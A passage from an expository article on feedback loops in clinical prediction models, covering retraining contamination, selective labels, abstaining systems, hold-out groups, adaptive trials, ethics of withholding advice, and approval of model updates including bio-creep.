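Here *r* is the share of bad outcomes that the model predicts, *a* is how often a correct warning leads to care the patient would not otherwise have received, *e* is how often that care works, and *s* is the share of the training data collected while the model was in use. The effective intervention rate is *a* × *e*. The table assumes that *r* is 70%.

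| Extra care after a warning | Care works | New data in training set | Outcomes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 100% | 6.3% |
| 80% | 60% | 25% | 8.4% |
| 80% | 60% | 100% | 34% |

Researchers can set these values freely in a simulation, but in a hospital they depend on the staff and treatments. Clinicians had already expected more than a third of the CHARTwatch alerts, so many of those alerts may have had little effect. A low missing share may also mean that the model isn't helping patients.

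In Adam and colleagues' simulation, false positives rose fastest when updates used only the most recent records and slowest when they used all past data, because the older records diluted the contaminated ones. Refitting on only the past year of data was one of the worst methods, although earlier research on data without feedback had recommended it as the quickest way to adapt to a new records system.

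But old data can be out of date, and a model that is never retrained can suffer from ordinary drift. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a hospital bed. Over six years, its average AUC was 0.875 without retraining and 0.893 with retraining every six months. That gain is about as large as the upper limit on CHARTwatch's loss from one retraining. The two studies concern different tasks, so they can't show whether retraining would help or harm a particular model on balance.

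A hospital may also retrain a model that is working well, because a model that helps prevent complications can look less accurate than it is. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this with a published hospital model. Its measured AUC dropped sharply as clinicians intervened more often and more effectively. They warn that hospitals may respond by updating or abandoning effective models.

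### Deleting contaminated records

An obvious remedy is to delete the records that the model may have changed. Adam and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- delete every patient whom the model flagged
- delete a random selection of patients recorded as having died, to remove the unexplained rise in deaths
- delete the flagged patients about whom the model was least confident.

Deleting every flagged patient worked best and came close to the ideal of deleting only the records known to be wrong. Random deletion was nearly as good, and deleting low-confidence cases was worse. But deleting flagged patients improved AUC even when there was no feedback, so some of its apparent benefit may not come from removing contaminated records.

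The method did less well in Vaid and colleagues' simulations, where deleting patients whose care had changed because of a prediction did not restore the mortality model's specificity. The method also requires a hospital to record which predictions clinicians acted on. Without such records, the hospital might have to exclude everyone with a positive prediction. The researchers also tried keeping the affected patients and marking them in the data, but the model relied too heavily on the marking and did worse on new patients.

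For CHARTwatch, Colacci and colleagues deleted the records of patients who had an alert but no bad outcome. They concluded that this may help, but it can also introduce a serious selection bias. Suppose a hospital has old records of 1,000 patients with a 40% risk of complications. A new model then flags the next 1,000 patients of the same kind, and its alerts prevent 40 of their 400 expected complications.

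| Records used for retraining | Complications | Patients | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All old and new records | 760 | 2,000 | 38% |
| Delete flagged patients without complications | 760 | 1,360 | 56% |
| Delete all flagged patients | 400 | 1,000 | 40% |

In the second row, the hospital deletes the records of 640 patients to remove 40 contaminated ones. The other 600 patients would have had no complications even without the alert, and their records show that most patients of this kind have none. Deleting them increases the error from 2 percentage points to 16. AUC might not reveal this, because the deletion raises the risk estimates of patients the model already ranks as high-risk.

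Deleting every flagged patient's record avoids this bias but leaves the hospital with no new data about high-risk patients. If better nursing had since cut their untreated risk to 30%, the model would still estimate 40%. Deletion can be a reasonable stopgap while the old records reflect current risk, but it can't replace new data from patients whose care the model did not influence.

### Models that learn clinicians' suspicions

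Records can mislead a model even when the model has not affected any outcomes. Doctors order tests and start treatment when they suspect an illness, so if a model uses those orders as inputs, its predictions may just reflect those suspicions. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on about 42.9 million hospital stays, which found that models using only administrative data and records of staff activity predicted outcomes almost as well as published models that used full health records.

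The best-known example is the first version of the Epic sepsis model, which produced a risk score every 20 minutes and used antibiotics as one of its inputs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. The study compared its performance at different stages of care, treating an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians suspected sepsis.

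| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model was no better than chance, because 5% of its flags were correct, which is about the overall rate of sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

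Some of the drop came from predicting earlier in a stay, when there is less information, rather than from copying clinicians. Kamran and colleagues tested this by building a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no current orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell by 0.15, which is 0.06 more, and that 0.06 is a better rough guide than the full drop to how much the Epic model depended on clinicians' orders. The study covered one medical centre.

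These results do not apply to Epic's current version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested version 2 on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, although staff received many alerts and few were correct. According to Yang and colleagues, the AUCs were still 0.80 to 0.90 when the test excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The newer version therefore seems to predict sepsis before clinicians place these orders, though they may already suspect it.

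Retraining could still contaminate Version 2. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Version 2 learns from each hospital's own records and that its inputs include medicines and procedures. If alerts from an earlier model prompted some of those treatments, the new version would partly learn from the earlier model's predictions. For instance, alerts might prompt doctors to give antibiotics to many patients without sepsis. A model retrained on those records could treat antibiotics as a weaker sign of sepsis, even for patients whose doctors had prescribed them on their own judgment. No published study appears to have measured this effect.

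### AI-written notes in the training data

Generative AI can also contaminate training data, because hospitals use it to draft reports and discharge summaries that developers may later train models on. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31.5% of US hospitals had deployed generative AI in clinical work and another 24.7% planned to do so soon.

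The researchers tested what happens when models are trained only on text generated by other models. They trained a first model on real clinical text and had it generate new text. They then trained a fresh copy of the original base model only on that output, and repeated the process for four generations. Starting from a fresh copy each time helped them separate the effect of the data from the effect of repeated training.

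The vocabulary of the generated reports fell from 12,078 words to about 200 when the starting point was 216,307 real radiology reports. Masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared in a sample of fourth-generation reports. A separate model that wrote reports from 9,781 chest X-rays also got worse, despite using real images. When an X-ray showed a critical problem, the model's reports wrongly stated that there were no acute findings 13.3% of the time at first and 40.3% by the fourth generation.

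Two physicians also edited 100 generated discharge summaries until they were fit for use. They had to change about 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, so even that model was far from ready for clinical use. In the last two generations, they had to change an average of 88%.

The X-ray model's general decline is consistent across several measures, but the figures for individual conditions need checking because some are unreliable. In one analysis, the model's ability to detect a collapsed lung fell from 82% to 30%. In another, by the fourth generation, the model reported a collapsed lung in 95% of all images and also classified 95% of images as normal.

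Adding real data greatly lowered a small language model's perplexity on real reports, a measure of how poorly the model predicts their text. After four generations without real data, perplexity was 211.5, about 39 times the starting value. With 25% real data it was 8.2, and with 75% it was 6.2. But with 25% real data, the generated reports still had a vocabulary of only 43 words, or 93 if the researchers first filtered the synthetic text for quality. Adding more synthetic text without real data did not stop the decline.

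These experiments show a possible danger, not harm to actual patients. The models learned from uncorrected text, whereas clinicians are supposed to check AI-written notes before signing them. Most real records also still contain laboratory results, measurements and human writing. The language models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters in the tests on written notes, and one dated from 2019. Larger models, which the study did not test, might lose information more slowly.

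Losing rare findings would be especially dangerous for a system that should abstain for rare patients. Suppose the invented hospital identified kidney failure from notes instead of blood tests, and AI-written notes left it out for half the patients who had it. The records would show about five kidney patients on drug B instead of ten. A new patient whose note omitted the diagnosis would also look like a common patient, so the system would recommend B when it should abstain.

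## How a system that abstains can still learn

Abstaining protects a patient from a recommendation based on weak evidence, but it does not strengthen that evidence. If every patient for whom the system abstains then receives the same drug, the system will never get data on how the other drug would have worked, and it will keep abstaining. Liaw and Plaut (2025) formalize this limit in *Learning When Not to Learn*. Their system either carries out its treatment policy and observes the result, or abstains and learns nothing about what the policy would have done.

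### How long the evidence takes to arrive

Suppose the invented hospital treats 200 patients with kidney failure a year, and the true complication rates are 20% on drug A and 10% on drug B. If a share *s* of these patients receives B, the number of patients that gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the difference (at the usual 5% significance level) is

*N* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*_B(1 − *p*_B)/*s* + *p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/(1 − *s*)] / (*p*_A − *p*_B)².

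| Share on B | Patients needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 392 | 2 |
| 20% | 510 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 1,545 | 7.7 |
| 1% | 7,190 | 36 |
| 0% | No number is enough | Never |

Equal randomisation takes two years to produce an answer. If doctors keep giving B to 5% of these patients, as they do now, getting the same answer takes nearly eight years. If they read the abstention as a warning against B and its share falls to 1%, it takes 36 years.

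The slow route also gives a less trustworthy answer because doctors would still be choosing who gets B. After eight years, the hospital could not tell whether B works better or whether the patients who got it were fitter. During the delay, between the 392nd patient and the 1,545th, usual care would also lead to about 110 complications that B would have prevented.

### Selective labels

The outcomes on B are missing because of selective labels, which arise when past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives the example of bail. If a judge denies bail, nobody can find out how the defendant would have behaved after release.

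*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded outcome as *Y* = *ZY*\*, where *Y*\* is the true outcome and *Z* is 1 if someone observed it and 0 if not. For drug B in the kidney group, *Z* is 1 for ten patients and 0 for the other 190, so the recorded outcome for those 190 is 0 whatever the true outcome. A program that treated those zeros as "no complication" would wrongly calculate B's complication rate as 1 in 200.

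A model trained only on cases with observed outcomes has to extrapolate to the rest. The model's confidence is little help, according to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), because nobody can check its accuracy on cases that never receive a label. The problem gets worse if the decision-maker saw something that isn't in the records.

One partial remedy uses differences between doctors, since a patient who would get A from one might get B from another. Suppose a rota assigns kidney patients to two doctors as if at random, and one doctor gives B to 1% of their patients while the other gives it to 20%. If the doctors' care is otherwise the same, comparing all of one doctor's patients with all of the other's avoids the bias from choosing fitter patients for B. But the overall complication rates would be 19.9% and 18%, and detecting a gap that small would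 take about 13,000 patients, or 67 years at this hospital. The method is more useful for a national network of records.

Abstained cases make a poor comparison group, even though clinicians treated them without the model's advice, because the model selected them for being unusual. At this hospital they all have kidney failure, and 19.5% of them have complications under usual care. The true advice-free risk for common patients is 10.5%, so using the abstained group's figure for them would nearly double the estimate. Weighting can't correct this, because the abstained group has no common patients to give extra weight to. Abstaining can also affect care, since clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment missed more needed treatments after an abstention.

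### Groups with little data

Risk estimates are more uncertain for people whose characteristics are rare in the training data, as *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* explains. A system that abstains when it is uncertain will therefore tend to abstain more for these people and take longer to learn about them. If the hospital treats 9,000 patients in the common group a year, equal randomisation would detect B's 3-point advantage for them in a little over four months. Detecting B's advantage in the kidney group would take two years, even though it is more than three times as large.

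Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine this imbalance under UK law in *Unequal Uncertainty*, using consumer credit and reoffending risk as their cases. They argue that abstention gives some people AI-assisted decisions and others unaided human decisions, and that under-represented groups are more likely to get the unaided ones. They consider it legally safer to show the uncertain prediction with a warning, but they say it is unclear whether this leads to better decisions. For the kidney group, a warning would still leave doctors with an estimate based on ten patients.

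A system can also abstain too little for a disadvantaged group. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five image and text datasets. Abstaining on the least confident cases raised average accuracy on every dataset but helped the worst-served group least. When models that compare pairs of sentences answered only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more, because the model was often most confident when it was wrong.

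One dataset contained chest X-rays, and the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, including those who have not yet been diagnosed. Abstaining more often did little to improve accuracy for the group on which the model performed worst, and sometimes lowered it.

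Those models are old, but *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) describes the same danger in recent clinical models. If a model's confidence is unreliable for some conditions, it can answer the harder or rarer cases and abstain on easier ones. A hospital therefore needs to know each group's abstention and error rates.

*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found, in experiments where people used prediction sets to make decisions, that making the sets contain the right answer equally often in every group made the results less fair. The paper recommends equalising the size of the sets instead, or how often a set contains a single answer. For a system that answers only when the set has one option, equalising single answers means abstaining equally often in each group. At the hospital, though, that would mean recommending a drug to kidney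 patients on the evidence of ten people, and the only real remedy for that group is more data.

### Hold-out groups and their size

A hold-out group is a random sample of patients whom doctors treat without the model's advice. Retraining on their records avoids a feedback loop in which each version of the model is trained on records already affected by the previous version's advice. The group should be large enough to train a good model, but every patient in it misses any benefit the advice would bring.

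Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues turn this into a formula. Out of *N* patients, the hospital holds out *n*. Let *k*₁ be the average cost per held-out patient, measured for example in complications, and let *k*₂(*n*) be the average cost per patient treated with a model trained on *n* held-out records. Then

total cost = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*).

The first term grows with the size of the hold-out group, and *k*₂(*n*) falls as the model improves. If *k*₂(*n*) = *c* + *a*/*n*, where *c* is the cost with a perfect model and *a* sets how quickly the model improves with data, the total is lowest at

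*n* = √[*aN*/(*k*₁ − *c*)].

A population four times as large needs a hold-out group only twice as large, so a smaller share of patients goes without advice. It is usually safer to hold out slightly too many patients than too few, because patient outcomes can worsen steeply when the group is too small.

Their worked case is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assume 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, or 400,000 pregnancies between updates. One method gives a best hold-out size of 10,271 women, with a 90% interval of 8,103 to 12,438. Another gives 13,313, but the expected number of cases is almost the same (8,172 and 8,164), so the exact size matters little. These results come from synthetic data designed to resemble the original records.

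The paper's figures imply roughly 15 to 30 extra cases among the 10,271 women, because doctors would be less accurate in choosing who should get aspirin. The whole population would have 600 to 1,200 fewer cases than with no score. That comparison overstates the advantage of a hold-out group, since keeping an old score would preserve some of the benefit. But Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that if risks drift, harm grows with the score's error, and the population is large enough, using a hold-out group eventually leads to less harm than never updating the score or retraining it naively.

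A hold-out group shows what happens under usual care without the model, but it does not create overlap between treatments. If the invented hospital held out the same share of its 9,200 patients, the group would contain about 236 people. Five of them would have kidney failure, and probably none of those five would receive B. The system already abstains for kidney patients, so holding some of them out would hardly change their care or the evidence about B. A hold-out group can keep the model's influence on care from biasing its estimates for common patients, but the lack of evidence about B in kidney patients needs a different remedy.

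### Randomising where the system abstains

If specialists consider both drugs acceptable in kidney failure, the hospital can set the system to offer randomisation between them whenever it abstains. *Arguing for Adaptive Clinical Trials in Sepsis* describes similar trials, in which a clinician submitting treatment orders through the electronic record can choose randomisation instead.

Randomizing treatment gives the most direct answer, because chance determines who gets B and hidden differences in fitness no longer bias the comparison. It also fixes a weakness in the abstention method of Sawarni and colleagues, which calculates the value of abstaining on the assumption, now true, that a coin toss decides the patient's treatment. The hospital also knows the exact propensity, or probability of getting B, and the method's guarantee is much stronger when this is 0.5 than when it is 0.05.

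Kidney patients in the trial bear its risks so that later kidney patients can benefit. If B is as good as assumed, the 392 patients in the trial would have about 59 complications, compared with 76 under usual care. If B's true complication rate is 29%, they would have about 96, compared with 80 under usual care. A monitoring committee could then stop the trial early, but some patients would already have been harmed. Sharing the trial among hospitals would reduce the delay, since ten hospitals of this size could recruit 392 patients in about ten weeks.

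Doctors would still exclude anyone who had a clear reason to take A, and some patients would refuse to take part. The result would apply only to those who enrolled, so the system should keep abstaining for the others.

### Adaptive trials

REMAP-CAP, an international trial for severe pneumonia, randomises patients during ordinary care. It has recruited more than 13,000 patients from more than 300 hospitals since 2016, according to *The Rise of Adaptive Platform Trials in Critical Care*. Patients can enter several comparisons at once, and the trial can add or drop treatments without restarting.

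*Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19* (Derde, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports one of these comparisons, which enrolled 2,274 critically ill patients in nine countries. Each hospital chose in advance at least two options it was willing to use, and a central computer assigned each patient to one of them. The design allowed the odds of assignment to change as results came in. Clinicians knew which drug each patient received, but not the odds or the overall results, so they could not use either to guess which drug was working better.

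In November 2020, tocilizumab met the trial's standard for being better than no immune drug. The trial stopped assigning patients to the control group but kept comparing the drugs with one another until April 2021. In total, 34% of patients on tocilizumab died in hospital, compared with 33% on sarilumab, 40% on anakinra and 37% in the control group. The probability that tocilizumab and sarilumab were equivalent was above the required 90% at the planned analysis, but fell to 85% once all the data were in. A decision triggered by interim results can therefore have weaker support in the final data.

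Even a randomised trial can lack overlap, because a centre that offers only one of the treatments contributes no direct comparison. *Glucocorticoid Treatment in Community-Acquired Pneumonia* reports that only 70 of the 101 centres in REMAP-CAP's comparison of hydrocortisone with standard care offered both options. The trial assigned 536 patients to hydrocortisone and 122 to standard care, but only 339 and 116 of them, respectively, were at those 70 centres.

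Response-adaptive randomisation shifts the odds of assignment towards the treatment that is doing better. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* gives the ethical case for it. Equal odds are reasonable at the start, when nobody knows which treatment is better, but they become harder to defend as evidence builds up against one treatment.

Uneven odds usually slow the answer. Suppose the hospital gave B to three kidney patients in four from the start. The trial would need about 597 patients and three years, instead of 392 patients and two years with even odds. Only 149 patients would receive A during the trial, compared with 196. Counting everyone treated in the first three years, including those who would get B after the shorter trial ended, the uneven odds would prevent about five complications. That figure assumes the hospital knew from the start which drug was better, and every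 other hospital would wait an extra year for the result.

Time trends are another hazard. Suppose drugs A and B are equally good, but better nursing cuts complications from 20% in the first year to 10% in the second. The trial treats 200 patients a year and gives B to half of them in the first year and 80% in the second. B's overall complication rate would be 13.8% and A's 17.1%, because a larger share of B's patients arrived after the nursing improved. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response‐adaptive designs for binary responses*, warn that this is a realistic concern for rare diseases, because recruitment takes so long. REMAP-CAP's analysis adjusts for each two-week period, which works well if every period has enough patients. A hospital with four kidney patients a week would need longer periods.

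Statisticians still disagree about the value of changing the odds of assignment to each treatment during a trial, and Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, say the published views are hard to reconcile. Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025) report in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials* that trials use the method less than other adaptive designs. Its opponents often cite the Michigan trial of ECMO for newborns in the 1980s, according to *The Bayesian Design of Adaptive Clinical Trials*. The odds shifted so fast that only one baby received conventional treatment. That baby died and the 11 on ECMO survived, which left doctors arguing about whether a comparison with one patient proved anything.

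### Bandits with safety limits

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options and receives only the result of the option it chose. Thompson sampling, which the Oralytics toothbrushing trial used, is one example. Bandits resemble response-adaptive trials, but they are usually designed to get the best total result over all patients rather than to establish which treatment is better. They also tend to rely on the assumption that later gains can make up for early mistakes, but those gains don't help a patient who has already died.

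Liaw and Plaut drop this assumption. In their model, abstaining always gives a reward of 0, while acting gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on how negative it can be. They prove that an algorithm that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee a good result if every patient is very unlike the familiar ones and the policy either helps them all or severely harms them all. The system can't tell which is true without treating someone. Trying the policy even once risks a catastrophe, but never trying it may deny everyone a benefit.

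The system can learn if some new patients resemble those it already has data on and similar patients respond similarly to treatment. Suppose treatment B is 3 points better than treatment A in patients with normal kidneys, and specialists are sure that each stage of kidney disease changes this advantage by no more than 2 points. B must then be at least 1 point better at the first stage, so the system can recommend it there. At the second stage B could be 1 point worse, so the system abstains. If results from the first stage show an advantage of 2.5 points, B must be at least half a point better at the second stage, and the system can recommend it there too.

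The danger is that the specialists could be wrong. If B builds up suddenly in the body once kidney function falls below some level, results from patients with milder disease would not reveal this. Liaw and Plaut's method relies on the same kind of assumption, and its guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of patient characteristics grows, so it suits problems with only a few.

Other bandits instead limit total harm by requiring results to stay above a fixed baseline, such as usual care minus a small allowance for experiments. Suppose the hospital accepts at most a 1% fall in the number of kidney patients who avoid complications. If it assumes that every patient given B will have a complication, it can give B to only one patient in 100. Results from the ten patients already on B suggest that at least 55% would avoid complications, which raises the limit to about three in 100. Doctors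 already give B to five in 100, so a limit this strict would make the system learn more slowly than it does now.

Patients who receive the less familiar drug bear the risk in all these methods, and a limit on total harm doesn't protect any one of them. If the algorithm randomises and records the probability it used for each patient, analysts can later correct for the unequal chances of getting each drug without guessing why each patient got the one they did. This works only if the probability of getting each drug stays well above zero. A bandit that has almost stopped using A collects too little data to show whether A has since become the better choice.

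### Whether withholding advice wrongs a patient

The objection to hold-out groups has four premises:

1. The model's advice gives patients better care on average.
2. A doctor owes each patient the best care available.
3. The hospital withholds the advice from some patients for the benefit of later ones.
4. Those patients have not agreed to this.

The conclusion is that the hospital wrongs them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) covers most of these points from a UK perspective.

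They accept the first premise, since a hospital that rejected it would have no reason to use the model. For the same reason, they don't think equipoise can justify a hold-out group. If the model has proved better than usual care, experts are not in doubt, and if it is no better, the hospital should switch it off. They allow an exception when a model is new and nobody knows whether it works. That exception could apply to many models, because good evidence that a model improves patients' outcomes is rare. It could apply again after several years of drift, when an old model may no longer be better than having no model.

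The second premise creates a conflict between the current patient and later ones. A doctor who wants the best for one patient will look at the score, but if every doctor does so, the records will contain no data unaffected by the score, and its next version will be worse for everyone. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that a hold-out group confines the harm to a few people, whereas the alternatives spread it across the whole population. This is a good reason for a health service to use a hold-out group, but not for an individual patient to accept being in one. The women in the pre-eclampsia hold-out group would carry a slightly higher risk, and most of the benefit would go to women who became pregnant later.

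The third premise is weaker than it looks, because held-out patients can still have every treatment and lose only one piece of information, the score. But Chislett and colleagues point out that a patient who knew a score was possible would reasonably expect to get one, so not telling patients about the hold-out group conflicts with a doctor's duty to be truthful.

Asking for consent would deal with the fourth premise, but volunteers differ from other patients, so a model trained on their data could be less accurate for groups who rarely volunteer. Consent also would not excuse serious harm. Another option is to hold out whole hospitals or districts at random. Doctors could then use all the information available to them locally, although patients' care would depend on where they live.

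Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a hold-out group is acceptable depends on the stakes. They see a reasonable case for one with SPARRA, the Scottish score for emergency admissions, because the risk is rarely immediate and the score is a small part of a family doctor's decision. They reject one for the Epic sepsis model because a missed case could kill a hospital patient within hours. Their objection assumes that the sepsis alerts help patients. Kamran and colleagues found that the model's first version predicted sepsis no better than chance before clinicians had acted, so withholding it might have harmed very few people. A hospital needs evidence of what its model achieves before it can judge whether withholding it is ethical.

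Equipoise is a stronger justification for randomising between A and B. If informed specialists disagree about which drug is better in kidney failure, a patient assigned to either one gets care that some of them would have chosen. The hospital has to establish that disagreement separately, because an abstention shows only that its own records contain too little evidence.

### When learning becomes research

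The main US rule on research with people defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Retraining a model to improve one hospital's own care may not count as research, but randomising kidney patients and publishing the result clearly does. Research normally requires consent, though an ethics committee can waive it if, among other conditions, the risk to patients is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. Chislett and colleagues note that UK hospitals don't necessarily need consent to train a model on patients' records or to use the model in their care, but they think withholding a score may ethically require consent.

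A trial that requires consent can still run inside routine care. *Implementation of the Randomized Embedded Multifactorial Adaptive Platform for COVID-19 (REMAP-COVID) trial* (Huang, McVerry and colleagues, 2021) describes how the first US health system to join set up remote consent and enrolment.

Under a definition based on purpose, the same hold-out group could count as maintenance if the hospital only wanted a better model, and as research if it also planned to publish, although the patients' risk would be identical. In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (2013), Faden, Kass and colleagues objected to this kind of distinction and argued that oversight should depend on what an activity does to patients, whether or not anyone calls it research. Their framework keeps the duties to respect patients, give each one the best care and avoid needless burdens. It adds duties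 to reduce unfair inequalities in health and to learn from care, and it gives patients a duty to contribute to that learning.

The duty to reduce inequalities supports studying groups like the kidney patients, whom an abstaining system would otherwise leave behind. In a 2014 follow-up, Faden, Beauchamp and Kass argued that some low-risk randomised comparisons of common treatments could go ahead with simplified consent, or with only a general notice to patients.

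Critics reply that the line between research and care matters to patients. Jerry Menikoff, who then led the US government office that protects research participants, stressed that doctors in ordinary care choose a treatment for the patient's good, whereas in a trial the choice also serves the study. The duty to contribute is also hard to defend where patients can't count on access to the care they help improve.

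A 2013 dispute over consent shows that accepted treatments are not always low-risk. The SUPPORT trial had randomly assigned about 1,300 very premature babies to a higher or lower range of blood oxygen, both within usual practice. Of the babies in the lower range, 19.9% died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher range. Menikoff's office said the consent forms had not properly explained the risks. Many researchers and ethicists defended the trial, partly because doctors had not known beforehand which range was safer.

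The invented hospital is in a similar position. Specialists may consider both drugs acceptable for patients with kidney failure, but one could cause twice as many complications as the other, and most patients would want to know that before a computer chose their drug. The hospital should therefore ask for consent, which the doctor could do in a short conversation when prescribing. A general notice is easier to justify for a hold-out group if the model only helps family doctors decide whom to call in for a check-up.

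## Testing and monitoring model updates

A trial or hold-out group gives a hospital better records, which engineers must then use to build a new version of the model. The new version can change which patients get a recommendation and which drug is recommended, so the hospital should test it as it would a new treatment, even if only the training data have changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment.

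### Checks before release

A reasonable sequence of checks is:

1. Run the new version silently on live patients, recording its output without showing it to anyone.
2. Compare it with the version in use and with the original, on the same patients.
3. Break the results down by patient group.
4. Test again when it abstains.
5. Make sure staff can restore the old version quickly.

Running a new version silently, with its output hidden from clinicians, catches practical faults such as a laboratory result that arrives in the wrong units. It can't show how clinicians will respond to the new version, and it can make that version look better than it is. Suppose the old and new versions each flag 100 patients with a 40% risk of complications, but they flag different patients. Doctors see only the old version's warnings and prevent half the complications among those patients. The records would then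 show 20 complications among the patients flagged by the old version and 40 among those flagged by the new one, so the new version would seem more accurate even though the two are equally good. A fairer test is to release the new version in randomly chosen wards and compare patients' outcomes with those in the other wards.

Results for each group matter because an update can make a model lose what it had learned about rare conditions, which *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) calls catastrophic forgetting. Small groups are hard to check, though. The invented hospital sees about 39 complications a year in kidney patients, so its measurement of the share of these that a model predicts is accurate only to within about 13 percentage points.

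In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) simulated repeated updates on records of 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. The models predicted which weeks would bring frequent episodes of very high glucose. Retraining on all past data gave an average AUC of about 0.65. Retraining on only the latest batch gave 0.61, and never retraining gave about the same. Using only the latest batch also tended to widen the differences between groups.

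The researchers also tested abstention after each update. Their system abstained when a patient's data were too far, on average, from the nearest cases in the training set. Abstaining usually improved accuracy on the remaining cases, but in one dataset it hardly helped and widened one of the gaps between age groups. The system abstained in more than a tenth of weeks for 8.4% of patients from lower-income households and 5.3% of those from higher-income ones.

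For a system that recommends treatments, this check should include cases in which abstaining is known to be right. Examples from the invented hospital are a kidney patient for whom drug B is an option and a 15-year-old, an age the records don't cover. If the new version recommends a drug for either patient, engineers should have to identify the new evidence that justifies it.

To restore an old version, the hospital has to keep that version's thresholds, abstention rules and data processing as well as the model. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes hospital units in which clinicians, statisticians and IT staff monitor models together and can revise or suspend them. Someone in such a unit should have the authority to switch versions at night. Switching back won't undo treatments that patients have already started, so those patients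 may need a separate plan.

### Bio-creep

A model can get steadily worse through a series of updates that each pass a test against the version before. This is called bio-creep, a term from drug research, where a non-inferiority test checks that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a chosen margin. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied the problem in medical software. They count an update as acceptable if

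*m*ₖ(new) ≥ *m*ₖ(old) − *ε* for every measure *k*, and *m*ₖ(new) > *m*ₖ(old) for at least one.

Here *m* is a measure of accuracy and *ε* is the margin. Suppose the measures are sensitivity (the share of patients with complications whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of patients without complications whom it doesn't flag), and the margin is 5 points. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates from one update to the next.

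| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Update 1 | 77.5% | 81.25% |
| Update 2 | 78.75% | 78.75% |
| Update 3 | 76.25% | 80% |
| Update 4 | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Update 10 | 73.75% | 73.75% |

Each update passes a test against the version before it, but after ten updates the model misses 26 of every 100 complications instead of 20 and raises more false alarms. Testing each update against the original model would have stopped update 2, which is worse than the original on both measures.

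Feng and colleagues simulated updates like these under several approval policies. When they compared each update only with the latest approved version, about nine passed, and sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%. When they required each update to be acceptable compared with every previously approved version, about one passed, and sensitivity ended at 77.8%.

Comparing updates only with the original is also too weak, because a version can be much worse than the best so far and still beat the original. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Sensitivity ended at 75% under this policy and 80% under the stricter one.

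The strict policy is slower to approve real improvements. When every proposed update was 4 points better than the version in use, average sensitivity over the simulation was 75% under the strict policy, 77% under the policy that compared updates with the latest version, and 79% under the policy that approved everything.

The guarantee also assumes that patients and data stay the same, which is a more serious weakness for a closed loop. In a simulation where different versions were better at different times, the strict policy ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for the original model if it was never updated. Averaged over the whole simulation, the gap was only about 2 percentage points. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) develops approval policies for changing data. The 2019 study also covers only software that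 informs clinicians, not software that prescribes treatment. To use its policies for choosing between A and B, the hospital would have to replace sensitivity with an estimate of patients' outcomes under each version, which is much less precise.

### Clinicians who know the old model

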